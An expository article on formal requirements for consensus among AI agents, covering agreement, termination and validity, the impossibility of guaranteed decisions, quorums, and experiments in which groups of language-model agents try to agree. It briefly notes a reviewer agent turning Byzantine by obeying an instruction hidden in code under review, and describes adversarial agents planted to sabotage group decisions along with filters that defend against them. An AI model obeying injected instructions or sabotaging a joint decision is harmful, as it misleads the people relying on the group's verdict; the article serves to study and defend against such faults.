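# Formal Requirements for Agreement and Joint Decisions Among AI Agents

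## What a requirement on a joint decision says

AI agents that work in a group often have to settle on a single answer, such as whether to install an update or which of two repair plans to follow. Computer scientists have studied this problem, which they call consensus, since around 1980. Their agents were ordinary programs on networked machines, and a typical database task required several machines to either all record a transaction or all discard it. Much of what the researchers learned concerns how to state the task. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do, but not how, and a designer can write one before building anything.

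A *run* is the complete history of a system, from the agents' first proposals through all their messages to their decisions. A specification defines which runs are acceptable. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of runs, and a program has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set. The program may use any method that meets this condition, whether the agents vote, obey a leader, or follow a protocol not yet discovered. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses this freedom by having agents built on large language models (LLMs) search for new consensus protocols, and it tracks how fast the discovered protocols are over 20 rounds of search. Such a search needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on any particular protocol.

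A specification covers every possible run of a system, including those with the worst-timed delays and the most damaging misbehaviour, so a hundred successful runs don't prove that the system meets it. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes this as a game. In one version, the designer supplies a protocol (the rules each agent must follow), an adversary then chooses how slow the messages will be, and the protocol must still be correct.

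### Four reviewers

Suppose four AI agents review a change to a program. Each proposes one of three verdicts: merge the change, send it back for revision, or reject it. The four must jointly choose one verdict, and at most one agent is faulty. In the usual notation, n is the number of agents and t is the largest number of faulty agents allowed, so here n = 4 and t = 1.

A reviewer's *proposal* is the verdict it puts forward, and its *decision* is the verdict it finally adopts as the group's. The two can differ, as when a reviewer proposes "revise" but decides "merge" after hearing the others. A reviewer cannot change its decision once made. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) models the decision as a register that an agent can write only once.

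An agent is *correct* if it follows the protocol throughout and *faulty* otherwise, however good or bad its judgement is. A correct reviewer may therefore overlook a serious security hole, and a faulty one may be right about the code.

Faults vary in severity. An agent with a crash fault behaves properly up to some moment, then stops for good. An agent with a Byzantine fault may do anything. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (Moumen, 2015) lists some of the possibilities: crashing, failing to send or receive messages, starting in an arbitrary state, or sending different values to different recipients. The last is the worst for four reviewers, because reviewer 4 can tell reviewer 1 "merge" and reviewer 2 "reject", and each of them then counts a different set of votes. A reviewer can be Byzantine without being malicious, for example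 if it obeys an instruction hidden in the code under review or merely garbles its output.

Requirements on a joint decision bind only the correct agents. Moumen explains that a Byzantine agent can decide anything, so no protocol can make it decide as the others do. Such an agent may also have announced several proposals, so "its proposal" may have no definite meaning.

### Delays and quorums

A designer also has to specify how the network may behave. In a *synchronous* network, messages arrive within a known time limit. If the limit is ten seconds, a reply from reviewer 4 should arrive within twenty seconds plus the time it needs to compute, which the model also bounds. If no reply arrives by then, the others can conclude that reviewer 4 is faulty. An *asynchronous* network has no such limit, so the others cannot tell whether a silent reviewer has crashed or is just slow. Because of this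 uncertainty, no deterministic protocol designed to tolerate one crash can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network. Fischer and colleagues proved that every such protocol has some run in which nobody ever decides.

*Partial synchrony* lies between the two. Messages may be arbitrarily late or lost until some moment that no agent knows, after which a limit on delay holds. Dwork and colleagues, who introduced this model of timing, also consider a variant in which a limit holds from the start but no agent knows its value. The first version describes reasonably well agents that call an AI model over the internet, where the service may stall and then recover.

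These assumptions determine the minimum group size. Dwork and colleagues show that, under partial synchrony, a group needs at least 2t + 1 members to tolerate t crashes and at least 3t + 1 to tolerate t Byzantine faults. The example therefore has four reviewers, the minimum needed to tolerate one Byzantine reviewer.

The same arithmetic underlies the *quorum*, a set of agents large enough that any two such sets share a member. Among four reviewers, any three form a quorum. Two groups of three share at least two reviewers, and since at most one reviewer is faulty, at least one of the shared reviewers is correct. Suppose nobody decides on a verdict until three reviewers have backed it, and a correct reviewer backs only one verdict. Then "merge" and "reject" cannot both get three backers, because some correct reviewer would have had to back both. A quorum of two would be too small, because two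 pairs need not overlap, and a quorum of four would let one crashed reviewer block the group forever. Even with a quorum of three, nobody decides if the reviewers split two against two. Protocols resolve such splits with further rounds, and most of their complexity comes from preserving the earlier guarantee from one round to the next.

### Agreement, termination and validity

The specification has three conditions. Let C be the set of correct reviewers, pᵢ the proposal of reviewer i, and dᵢ its decision over the whole run, with dᵢ = ⊥ if it never decides.

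*Agreement*: no two correct reviewers decide differently.

> For all i and j in C: dᵢ = dⱼ, or dᵢ = ⊥, or dⱼ = ⊥.

*Termination*: every correct reviewer eventually decides.

> For all i in C: dᵢ ≠ ⊥.

*Validity*: if all correct reviewers propose the same verdict, no correct reviewer decides on any other.

> For every verdict v, if pᵢ = v for all i in C, then dᵢ is v or ⊥ for all i in C.

Names for these conditions vary; Dwork and colleagues call the first "consistency" and the third "strong unanimity". The third is one of many ways to tie decisions to proposals, and it is fairly permissive. If the correct reviewers propose "merge", "merge" and "revise", it allows any verdict, including a "reject" that none of them proposed.

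The other two conditions are as necessary as agreement. Three trivial protocols show that each condition rules out something the other two allow.

| What each correct reviewer does | Agreement | Termination | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decides "reject" | holds | holds | fails |
| Never decides | holds | fails | holds |
| Decides on its own proposal at once | fails | holds | holds |

Reviewers that always decide "reject" satisfy agreement and termination without reading the code, but they violate validity in any run where all the correct reviewers propose "merge". *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of fixed decision to explain why the definition of consensus needs a validity condition. It also proves that, under partial synchrony with n ≤ 3t, a protocol can satisfy a validity condition only if some fixed decision is always admissible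 under that condition. If one of three reviewers may be Byzantine, any validity condition they can guarantee could therefore also be met by always giving the same answer.

Fischer and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that each value be the outcome of some run, because they wanted their impossibility proof to cover as many protocols as possible. This rules out "always reject" but little else, since a protocol that answered a unanimous "merge" with "reject", and a unanimous "reject" with "merge", would still pass.

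Reviewers that never decide satisfy agreement and validity, since they make no decisions that could conflict or be wrong, but they violate termination. Reviewers that each adopt their own proposal terminate at once and satisfy validity, because they decide on the shared value when all proposals match, but they violate agreement when proposals differ. The three conditions are still compatible, since the protocols of Dwork and colleagues meet all of them for four reviewers and one Byzantine fault under partial synchrony.

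### Things that must not happen and things that must

The silent group satisfies agreement and validity, but not termination, because the first two only forbid certain outcomes. Agreement and validity are *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens. Termination is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property has no such point, because however a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the property.

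If one correct reviewer decides "merge" and another decides "reject", the run has violated agreement, and nothing later can repair it because decisions are final. A log file that records both decisions therefore proves the violation. Reviewers who have been silent for an hour, or even a year, might still decide in the next minute, so a log file cannot prove that a system violated termination, however long the log is.

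Engineers who cannot wait indefinitely replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every correct reviewer decides within ten minutes" is a safety property by the definition above, because once a correct reviewer misses the deadline, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. This stronger requirement can be tested using a log, but a slow network can cause it to be violated.

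Alpern and Schneider proved that every property whatever is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so the division leaves nothing out. It also tells the designer what kind of proof to look for. For safety, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever. (Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, has separate symbols for "always" and "eventually".)

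Designers usually treat the two kinds of requirement unequally. Dwork and colleagues require safety however badly the network behaves, but termination only if message delays eventually come under a limit. They argue that requiring safety on every network demands nothing extra of a protocol that is already correct whenever delays eventually come under a limit. Suppose such a protocol broke agreement on a network where delays never did. The violation would happen at a definite moment, and the network could have recovered just after it. The protocol would then have failed in a run where it was supposed to be correct.

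### When the reviewers are language models

Fischer and colleagues and Civit and colleagues both treat an agent as a deterministic machine, which always takes the same step given the same state and message. A language model's output, however, is a random sample, so the same reviewer looking at the same code may propose "merge" one time and "revise" the next. The three conditions still apply, because they describe runs regardless of what produced them. Theories that assume a particular way of revising opinions apply less well to language models. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) used eight language models and 73,080 exchanges to test three assumptions behind the classical models in which agents reach consensus by averaging their neighbours' opinions, and found that all three failed.

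Randomness does change what a designer can promise: a requirement may have to hold in most runs rather than every run, and for some groups even that is optimistic. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents all settled on one of the numbers first proposed in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agent. Most failures were of liveness, meaning the agents ran out of rounds. With the larger of the two models, removing the prompt's warning that malicious agents might be present raised the success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%, although none was present either way. Both models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), so the figures are poor evidence about the strongest current systems.

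The bound of 3t + 1 offers no protection here, because it only concerns which protocols exist. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tests a group of seventeen agents, two of them Byzantine, although a group that size could in principle tolerate five. With only their prompts to guide them, agents running a small Llama model agreed in between zero and eight of every ten trials, depending on the settings. When ordinary code first discarded the two highest and two lowest numbers each agent received, they agreed in all ten. That is encouraging for designs in which ordinary software handles part of the protocol and the model supplies the proposals. However, Anand and Pappas count a trial as a success if all honest agents end on the same number, whichever it is, so agents that always answered 25 would succeed every time. This is the same problem as with "always reject". Berdoz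 and colleagues avoid it by accepting only a number that some honest agent held at the start.

Free text causes another problem, because the agreement condition contains dᵢ = dⱼ, which presupposes a rule for when two decisions are the same. "Fine to merge once the tests pass" could count as "merge" or "revise". Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that a system of language models cannot count on a message arriving in the expected form, only in something close to it most of the time, and that meanings can drift over several exchanges with no visible error at any step. The obvious fix is to make each reviewer choose one of three permitted words and give its reasons alongside as text, much as Berdoz and colleagues did with numbers. This makes the decisions comparable, but two reviewers may still mean different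 things by "revise".

Both experiments with numbers gave the agents no reason to prefer one number over another. Reviewers may well have a preference, for instance if one of them wrote the code. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) studies language models that must reach consensus while their goals conflict, and singles out ChatGPT 5.6-sol for following the majority strictly and showing little stubbornness. The old vocabulary describes a more stubborn reviewer poorly, because an agent that carries out every step of the protocol is correct by the definitions above, even if it proposes "merge" round after round until the others give in.

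## Agreement and termination

Suppose reviewer 4 decides "merge", merges the change into the program, and crashes before sending its last messages. The other three, unaware of this, decide "reject". Agreement still holds because it applies only to correct agents, and a reviewer that crashes counts as faulty for the whole run. But the change is still in the program. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a stronger form of agreement. Weaker forms exist for groups that can tolerate some difference between decisions.

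### Four forms of agreement

*Exact agreement* is the condition used so far: no two correct agents decide differently. *Uniform agreement* extends it to agents that fail later.

> For all i and j, correct or not: dᵢ = dⱼ, or dᵢ = ⊥, or dⱼ = ⊥.

Both forms of agreement appear in the 1985 paper by Fischer and colleagues. In the introduction, only the nonfaulty processes must choose the same value. Under the formal definition, no reachable state of the system may contain two different decision values, even if one was left by a process that has since stopped. The difference matters when a decision triggers an action that others cannot undo, such as a payment or a release. The stricter form, uniform agreement, makes sense only for crashes and similar faults, not for Byzantine ones.

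When a decision is a quantity, small differences between agents may be harmless. If reviewers give the change a risk score from 0 to 10, it may matter little that one settles on 6.1 and another on 6.2. *Approximate agreement* within a distance ε (epsilon) requires that any two correct agents that decide satisfy |dᵢ − dⱼ| ≤ ε. The designer must therefore define a distance between decisions such as "merge", "revise" and "reject" before this requirement can apply to them. If decisions are whole numbers and ε is below 1, approximate agreement is the same as exact agreement, as Anand and Pappas point out for their own experiment.

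The last form, *agreement on at most k values*, limits how many different decisions the correct agents may reach. With k = 1, it is exact agreement. A larger k suits a group that has to narrow its options, for example from ten repair plans to two that engineers will try side by side.

Four runs with risk scores distinguish the four forms. Reviewer 4 crashes in all four runs, after deciding in the first two and without deciding in the other two.

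| Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 decide | Reviewer 4 decides | Exact | Uniform | Within 1 | At most two values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 6, 6, 6 | 2 | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| 6, 6.5, 7 | nothing | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| 2, 2, 9 | nothing | fails | fails | fails | holds |

The last two rows show that neither of the weaker forms implies the other. Scores of 6, 6.5 and 7 are close together but are three different values, while scores of 2 and 9 are only two values but are far apart.

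### Why no protocol can promise a decision

All four forms are safety properties, so a group that never decides satisfies them all. Fischer and colleagues proved that no non-trivial deterministic protocol can also guarantee termination on an asynchronous network where one agent may crash.

The impossibility proof makes favorable assumptions about everything except timing. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order. No agent lies. At most one agent stops, without warning, and the others have no clocks and cannot detect that it has stopped. The proof requires only that *some* agent eventually decides, whereas a useful protocol would need every correct agent to do so. Since no protocol can meet this weaker requirement, none can meet a stronger one under the same conditions.

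The proof is short enough to follow with the four reviewers and two verdicts, "merge" and "reject". A state of the system consists of everything in the reviewers' memories together with all messages still in transit. Call a state *open* if the run could still end in either verdict, and *settled* if only one remains possible. (The paper's terms are bivalent and univalent.)

Some starting state must be open. Suppose instead that the proposals always settled the verdict in advance. Some set of proposals leads to "merge" and another to "reject", and changing one reviewer's proposal at a time turns the first set into the second. The verdict must flip at some step, so there are two starting states, one settled on "merge" and one on "reject", that differ only in one reviewer's proposal, say reviewer 3's. If reviewer 3 crashes before it does anything, the others must still decide, because the protocol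 is supposed to tolerate one crash. They see the same things in both cases and so reach the same verdict, which contradicts the assumption that the two states were settled on different verdicts.

The harder step is to show that an open state can be kept open. Take an open state and any message waiting in it, say one for reviewer 2. The claim is that the network can deliver this message, perhaps after some other steps, and still leave the state open. Suppose it could not. Delivery would then always settle the verdict, on "merge" from some states and on "reject" from others, and somewhere there would be two states a single step apart from which delivery settled it differently. There are two possibilities for that single step:

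- It belongs to another reviewer. Then the order of the step and the delivery makes no difference, because neither affects the other. The system could therefore pass from a state settled on one verdict to a state settled on the other, which is impossible.
- It belongs to reviewer 2 itself. Let reviewer 2 go silent just before the step. The others have to decide without it, since for all they know it has crashed. But it may only be slow. When it wakes, it can receive the message at once, which leads to one verdict, or take the other step first, which leads to the opposite one. Both verdicts would then still be possible after the others had decided, which is also impossible.

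The network can now keep the group undecided for ever. It delivers to each reviewer in turn its oldest waiting message, adding whatever other steps are needed to keep the state open. In the resulting run, every reviewer keeps working and receives all its messages, but none decides. No crash is needed to prevent a decision. Because a crash is possible, the others cannot wait for the one reviewer whose next step would settle the decision.

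The timing of the crash matters. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a strict majority of agents are alive at the start and none dies during the run. Each agent first waits to hear from enough others to form a majority with itself. The agents then exchange lists of whom they heard from, use these lists to identify the same core group, and apply any fixed rule to that group's proposals. With four reviewers, the protocol still reaches a decision if one is dead from the start. No protocol can always reach a decision if a reviewer may stop halfway.

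### Ways round the result

The theorem proves that a bad run exists but doesn't establish how likely it is. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result didn't mean such problems were unsolvable in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing or weakening the requirements, for example to termination with probability 1. Designers have since used both approaches. *pBeeGees* (2025), which presents a Byzantine consensus protocol, divides later consensus algorithms into those that assume partial synchrony and those that use randomness.

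Randomness works because even an unlucky schedule cannot depend on coin flips that haven't happened yet. Suppose four reviewers are split two against two and each flips a fair coin to choose its next proposal. All four match with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. The chance that they still haven't matched after 20 rounds is (7/8)²⁰, about 7 per cent, and after 50 rounds it is about 0.1 per cent. An endless run of mismatches remains possible but has probability zero. Real protocols need extra steps to stop a reviewer from deciding on a match that others did not see.

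Language models sample their answers, so a group of them is not deterministic and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But sampling alone doesn't establish that the group will terminate with probability 1. That requires a reason to think that every stretch of the run has at least some minimum chance of success, and a prompt doesn't provide one. Anand and Pappas tested fifteen honest agents with six Byzantine ones, a ratio that a suitable protocol could tolerate. The honest agents agreed in none of ten trials with a limit of 10 rounds, and they did no better with limits of 20 or 30.

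Under partial synchrony, a protocol can stay deterministic if it uses timeouts. An agent waits for a set period and then moves on, for instance to a new leader. *Odontoceti* (2025), another protocol paper, describes such timeouts as necessary for deterministic protocols even on networks that eventually become synchronous. A timeout that is too short only wastes a round, provided that the safety properties never depend on it. The remaining difficulty is getting the agents into the same round and keeping them there long enough to finish, which *pBeeGees* treats as the condition for termination.

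The third way is to weaken the requirement. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems of autonomous agents, cites the 1985 result and explicitly rejects the requirement that the system always eventually reaches a stable state. It replaces this with a requirement that holds only under partial synchrony and within the permitted number of faults. Safety remains unconditional, so no agent's action takes effect without agreement. The conditional requirement does not overstate what is possible, but the model has no timeout, change of leader, failure detector or source of randomness to bring the agents to a decision once the network recovers. The text lists this as an open question.

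A designer can also weaken agreement instead of termination. Suppose the four reviewers rank the verdicts by caution, with "reject" first, then "revise", then "merge". Each reviewer sends its proposal to all the others, waits until it has three proposals including its own, and decides on the most cautious of the three. At most one reviewer crashes, so everyone still running eventually has three proposals and decides. Each of them misses at most one of the four proposals, so it decides on either the most cautious proposal or the next one. The group is therefore guaranteed to terminate with at most two different decisions, in the same network where agreement on one value is impossible. With up to t crashes, the same argument gives at most t + 1 values. If two candidate verdicts are acceptable, for example because a human chooses between them, the designer can avoid the impossibility.

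### Language models without a protocol

Most systems built from language models have no consensus protocol in this sense. Instead, the agents are prompted to agree and then talk to each other. Berdoz and colleagues tested how well this works under much easier conditions than those of the 1985 theorem, using a synchronous network in which every agent receives messages from every other.

Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group must agree on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent proposes a number, gives a short public justification, and then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

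Without faulty agents, the overall success rate was 41.6 per cent, with Qwen3-14B at 67.4 per cent and the smaller Qwen3-8B at 15.8. Larger groups did worse, with 46.6 per cent for four agents and 33.3 for sixteen. A trivial rule would have succeeded every time if each agent had announced its starting number in the first round and then adopted the smallest number announced. The task was therefore not hard, and the agents failed because they did not settle on a common method and the set-up did not supply one.

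Qwen3-14B also converged in half the time when the prompt left out the warning about malicious agents, but the two prompts differed in other ways. The one without the warning told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another. The one with the warning gave two accounts of how to win, one requiring all agents to propose the same number and the other requiring only the honest agents to do so. An agent that suspects a saboteur could reasonably conclude from the first account that winning is impossible. The experiment shows that wording matters a good deal, but it can't separate the effects of suspicion, reassurance and a confusing rule.

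Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. The Byzantine agents mostly prevented the group from reaching a decision and rarely caused a wrong one. The stopping rule gave them some help. When there were four of them, the game could end early without a Byzantine vote only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. These Byzantine agents were also weaker than the theory permits, because they had to send the same message to everyone. The study tests only one sabotage strategy, and a stronger model might find the trivial rule.

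### Stronger models

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on an easier version of the problem. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on 0 or 1, with no faulty agents, and each agent could talk only to its neighbours in a network. Every group had enough rounds for information to cross the network and return. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every instance, while Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 69 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 67 per cent. The task was much easier than the game with 51 numbers, because there were only two options and the group could pick either, so the perfect scores don't refute Berdoz and colleagues. They do show that failure to agree is not inherent in prompted agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85 per cent of the small instances but almost none with 100 agents.

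A simple model of how agents follow a majority helps to explain the effect of size. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two options with arbitrary labels. One agent at a time saw the current opinions of all the others and chose again. Let m be the margin of the first option, which is +1 if everyone holds it, −1 if everyone holds the second, and 0 at an even split. For nearly all the models tested, the probability of choosing the first option came close to

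> P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with β = 0 chooses either option with probability 0.5. In a group of fifty split 30 to 20, the majority's lead as a share of the group, m, is 0.2, so an agent with β = 1 joins the majority with probability 0.60 and one with β = 3 with probability 0.77.

Unanimity requires β to grow with the size of the group. When nearly everyone already agrees, a single agent still deviates with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of deviations among N agents is about N·e^(−2β) in each round of updates. That number is below one only if β is larger than about ½ ln N, which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues give. The threshold is about 2 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand. The measured β of most models fell as groups grew, and the group size at which it drops to the threshold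 is the largest that can coordinate in a reasonable time. They put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they found no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

These agents can see all the others and have no preferred outcome. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* tests agents that see only their neighbours and have conflicting preferences. Thirty-six agents must all choose the same colour within 50 rounds to earn anything, but half of them earn £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. Six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by far the strongest model in any of these tests of agreement, agreed in 129 of 180.

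Its results depended heavily on who could see whom. In each setting it played 30 games.

| Network | Agents may message neighbours | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 | 28 |
| Small world (clusters with many shortcuts) | 30 | 23 |
| Nine groups of four, each linked to the next | 18 | 0 |

The zero arises because agents follow the majority they see, a habit that helps elsewhere. Once all four members of a small group hold red, each sees a red majority and never changes, even if the next group is entirely blue. Messages helped GPT-5.6 Sol because it used them to pass on information about more distant agents, for example that a larger blue cluster existed beyond a neighbour. The open models mostly sent generic appeals to agree and gained nothing from messages to neighbours. Two of them did well when every message reached the whole network, with Mistral Large agreeing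 in 28 of 30 games and Qwen 2.5 3B in all 30. When the researchers also let Mistral Large write to one agent privately, its successes fell from 28 to 13.

These rates also depend on what counts as a decision. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed the discussions of 100 human groups working on a logic puzzle, with one agent for each participant. The share of human groups that had reached full consensus ranged from 24 to 57 per cent depending on the scoring rule, partly because about a fifth of the participants never posted. A scoring rule must either count a silent member as having failed to decide or leave that member out, and a specification makes the same choice when it defines the set of correct agents. In both of Shao's adjusted comparisons, the language-model groups reached consensus more often than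 the human groups, by at least 34 percentage points, and their consensus did not track whether the answer was right. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) observed that agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so matching answers may not last.

### Filtering extreme values

Anand and Pappas used ordinary code to discard the extreme numbers before passing the rest to the model. A small example shows why this works. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 are correct and have risk scores of 4, 5 and 6. Reviewer 4 is Byzantine and reports a score of 10 to reviewers 1 and 3, but 0 to reviewer 2. Each correct reviewer drops the lowest and highest of the four scores it has, including its own, and adopts the average of the other two.

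- Reviewers 1 and 3 have 4, 5, 6 and 10. They keep 5 and 6 and move to 5.5.
- Reviewer 2 has 0, 4, 5 and 6. It keeps 4 and 5 and moves to 4.5.

The gap between the correct reviewers has shrunk from 2 to 1. Whatever reviewer 4 sends, the gap at least halves in every round, because each correct reviewer still has the middle of the three correct scores after trimming, and this moves their new scores closer together. After five rounds, the correct reviewers are within 0.1 of one another. No fixed number of rounds guarantees that the gap closes completely, so this method produces approximate rather than exact agreement. It also keeps every correct reviewer's score between the lowest and highest correct scores, because trimming always removes a false score outside that range.

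Anand and Pappas found that with fifteen honest agents that all receive one another's messages, the filter raised the success rate to about 100 per cent however many Byzantine agents they added. It worked even when the designer misjudged the number of Byzantine agents. With f, the number of values trimmed from each end, fixed at 6, the agents agreed in all ten trials whether there were zero, two or four Byzantine agents. Without the filter, they agreed in six, three and two of the ten trials, respectively.

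The filter raised the score from six to ten even when there was no adversary to defend against. A likely reason is that trimming narrows the set of numbers the agents choose from, which gives them part of the common method that their prompts left out.

These figures are measurements and carry no guarantee, because the theorem behind the filter assumes that each agent applies a fixed rule such as averaging after filtering, whereas a language model may propose anything. The adversaries were also unusually easy to defend against. They were told to push towards 0 or 50, the values that trimming removes, and were not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could stay inside the honest range. The weakness of these adversaries probably also explains why the filter kept working with more Byzantine agents than any protocol can tolerate in the worst case.

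When agents hear from only some of the others, filtering needs a suitable network. Anand and Pappas use a condition that, informally, must hold for every way of setting aside up to f agents as possibly faulty and choosing two non-overlapping groups from the rest. In at least one of the two groups, some agent must hear from at least f + 1 agents outside its own group, not counting those set aside. The filter may discard f of these agents' messages, and at least one must remain. They checked every possible division of a dense network and found that it met the condition for up to four Byzantine agents. Within that limit, agents without the filter already agreed most of the time, so the filter added little.

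The network of nine linked groups of four, on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed, falls well short of this condition. In the usual construction of that network, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its group, but tolerating a single fault would require two. Adding the filter could make things worse, since an agent would tend to discard the input from its only outside neighbour.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers for correctness, because free text has no highest and lowest values to trim. The agent also scores its own answer, drops up to F of the neighbours that score lower, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent is assumed to have. The network must be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two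 non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. This ensures that dropping F neighbours never splits the network into isolated parts.

They compared the method with an earlier one that weights each answer by the confidence its sender reports, which an adversary can defeat by always reporting full confidence. The test used four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three such adversaries on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. The majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 10 per cent of problems under the earlier method and on 93.3 per cent under the new one. The same four agents had answered every problem correctly before the discussion, so the new filter limited the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it.

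Three adversaries among seven agents is more than exact Byzantine agreement can tolerate in general. The result is possible because each agent can check the right answers to these problems for itself, whereas the reviewers' choice between "merge" and "revise" may not have such an answer. Lee and colleagues also measure correctness, not agreement, and test only groups of seven or nine agents against one kind of adversary. Their method fails if an agent is confidently wrong, because it then scores the correct answers below its own and discards them. The method also requires many model calls, 91 per question with seven agents and six rounds of exchange.

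## Validity, or which decisions are admissible

Trimming extreme risk scores keeps each correct reviewer's resulting score within the range that correct reviewers proposed. This guarantee is a validity condition because it limits which decisions are admissible. The validity condition used so far is weaker for numbers, since it applies only when all correct reviewers propose the same value. Designers can choose among many validity conditions, and the choice determines how many agents a group needs and sometimes whether any protocol can work.

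### A set of admissible decisions for every configuration

Civit and colleagues, in *On the Validity of Consensus*, put all these conditions into one form. An *input configuration* lists the correct agents in a run together with their proposals. At most t agents are faulty, so it has between n − t and n entries. If reviewer 4 is faulty and the others propose "merge", "merge" and "revise", the configuration is

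> c = [1: merge, 2: merge, 3: revise].

Reviewer 4 does not appear in the configuration, regardless of what it told the others. A *validity property* is a function val that maps each configuration c to a non-empty set val(c) of admissible decisions. A protocol satisfies the property if, in every run, the correct agents decide only on values in val(c), where c is that run's configuration.

Four reviewers with three verdicts have 189 possible configurations, 81 with all four correct and 108 with one faulty. A validity property assigns each configuration one of the seven non-empty sets of verdicts as its admissible decisions, so there are 7¹⁸⁹ validity properties, a number with 160 digits. Most are absurd, such as one that admits only "reject" after a unanimous "merge", but the theorems below cover them all.

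Three properties have standard names. *Weak validity* restricts the decision only if no agent is faulty and all propose the same value:

> val(c) = {v} if c contains all n agents and each proposes v; otherwise val(c) contains every value.

*Strong validity* is the condition called simply "validity" in the earlier examples:

> val(c) = {v} if every agent in c proposes v; otherwise val(c) contains every value.

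*Correct-proposal validity* requires that some correct agent proposed the decision:

> val(c) = {v : some agent in c proposes v}.

The table shows what they admit when at least three reviewers are correct.

| Configuration | Weak | Strong | Correct-proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct, all propose "merge" | merge | merge | merge |
| Reviewer 4 faulty, the others propose "merge" | any verdict | merge | merge |
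| Reviewer 4 faulty, the others propose "merge", "merge", "revise" | any verdict | any verdict | merge or revise |

Each set in a row contains the one to its right, so a protocol that satisfies correct-proposal validity also satisfies the other two. Weak validity offers little protection, because a single faulty reviewer makes every verdict admissible.

Authors use different names for these conditions. York University's *Exercise #6* (2008), a course problem sheet, uses "weak validity" for what is called strong validity here, and "strong validity" for correct-proposal validity. It also points out that the two are equivalent when there are only two possible proposals. If correct reviewers choosing between "merge" and "reject" are unanimous, both conditions admit only their verdict. If they split, both conditions admit either verdict, since each has a correct proposer. The equivalence fails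 with a third verdict. When the correct reviewers split between "merge" and "revise", strong validity still admits "reject", but correct-proposal validity does not, because no correct reviewer proposed it.

### Numbers, rankings and signatures

Strong validity is nearly useless for measurements. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of agents that must agree on the temperature of a room. Small errors make their readings differ, so the correct agents are hardly ever unanimous. When they aren't, strong validity lets the group adopt a faulty agent's reading, however far off it is. Several other conditions suit numbers better. Suppose the correct reviewers give risk scores of 4, 5 and 9.

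- *Median validity* requires a decision close to the median of the correct proposals, here 5.
- *Interval validity* requires a decision close to the k-th smallest correct proposal. With k = 1, that is 4.
- *Convex-hull validity* requires a decision within the range of the correct proposals, here anything from 4 to 9. If each proposal is a point on a map, the range becomes the smallest convex region that contains all the correct points.

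Once the designer has defined "close", the correct proposals alone determine which decisions are admissible, so the formalism covers all three. It does so only for exact agreement, not approximate agreement.

A range makes no sense when numbers only label the options. If the correct agents propose repair plans 1 and 3, plan 2 lies between them numerically but may have nothing in common with either. For such choices, Constantinescu and colleagues point to *Pareto validity*, from voting theory. Agents submit rankings, and the group may not choose an option if every correct agent ranks the same alternative above it. None of these conditions establishes whether a decision is right, which requires a separate standard of quality.

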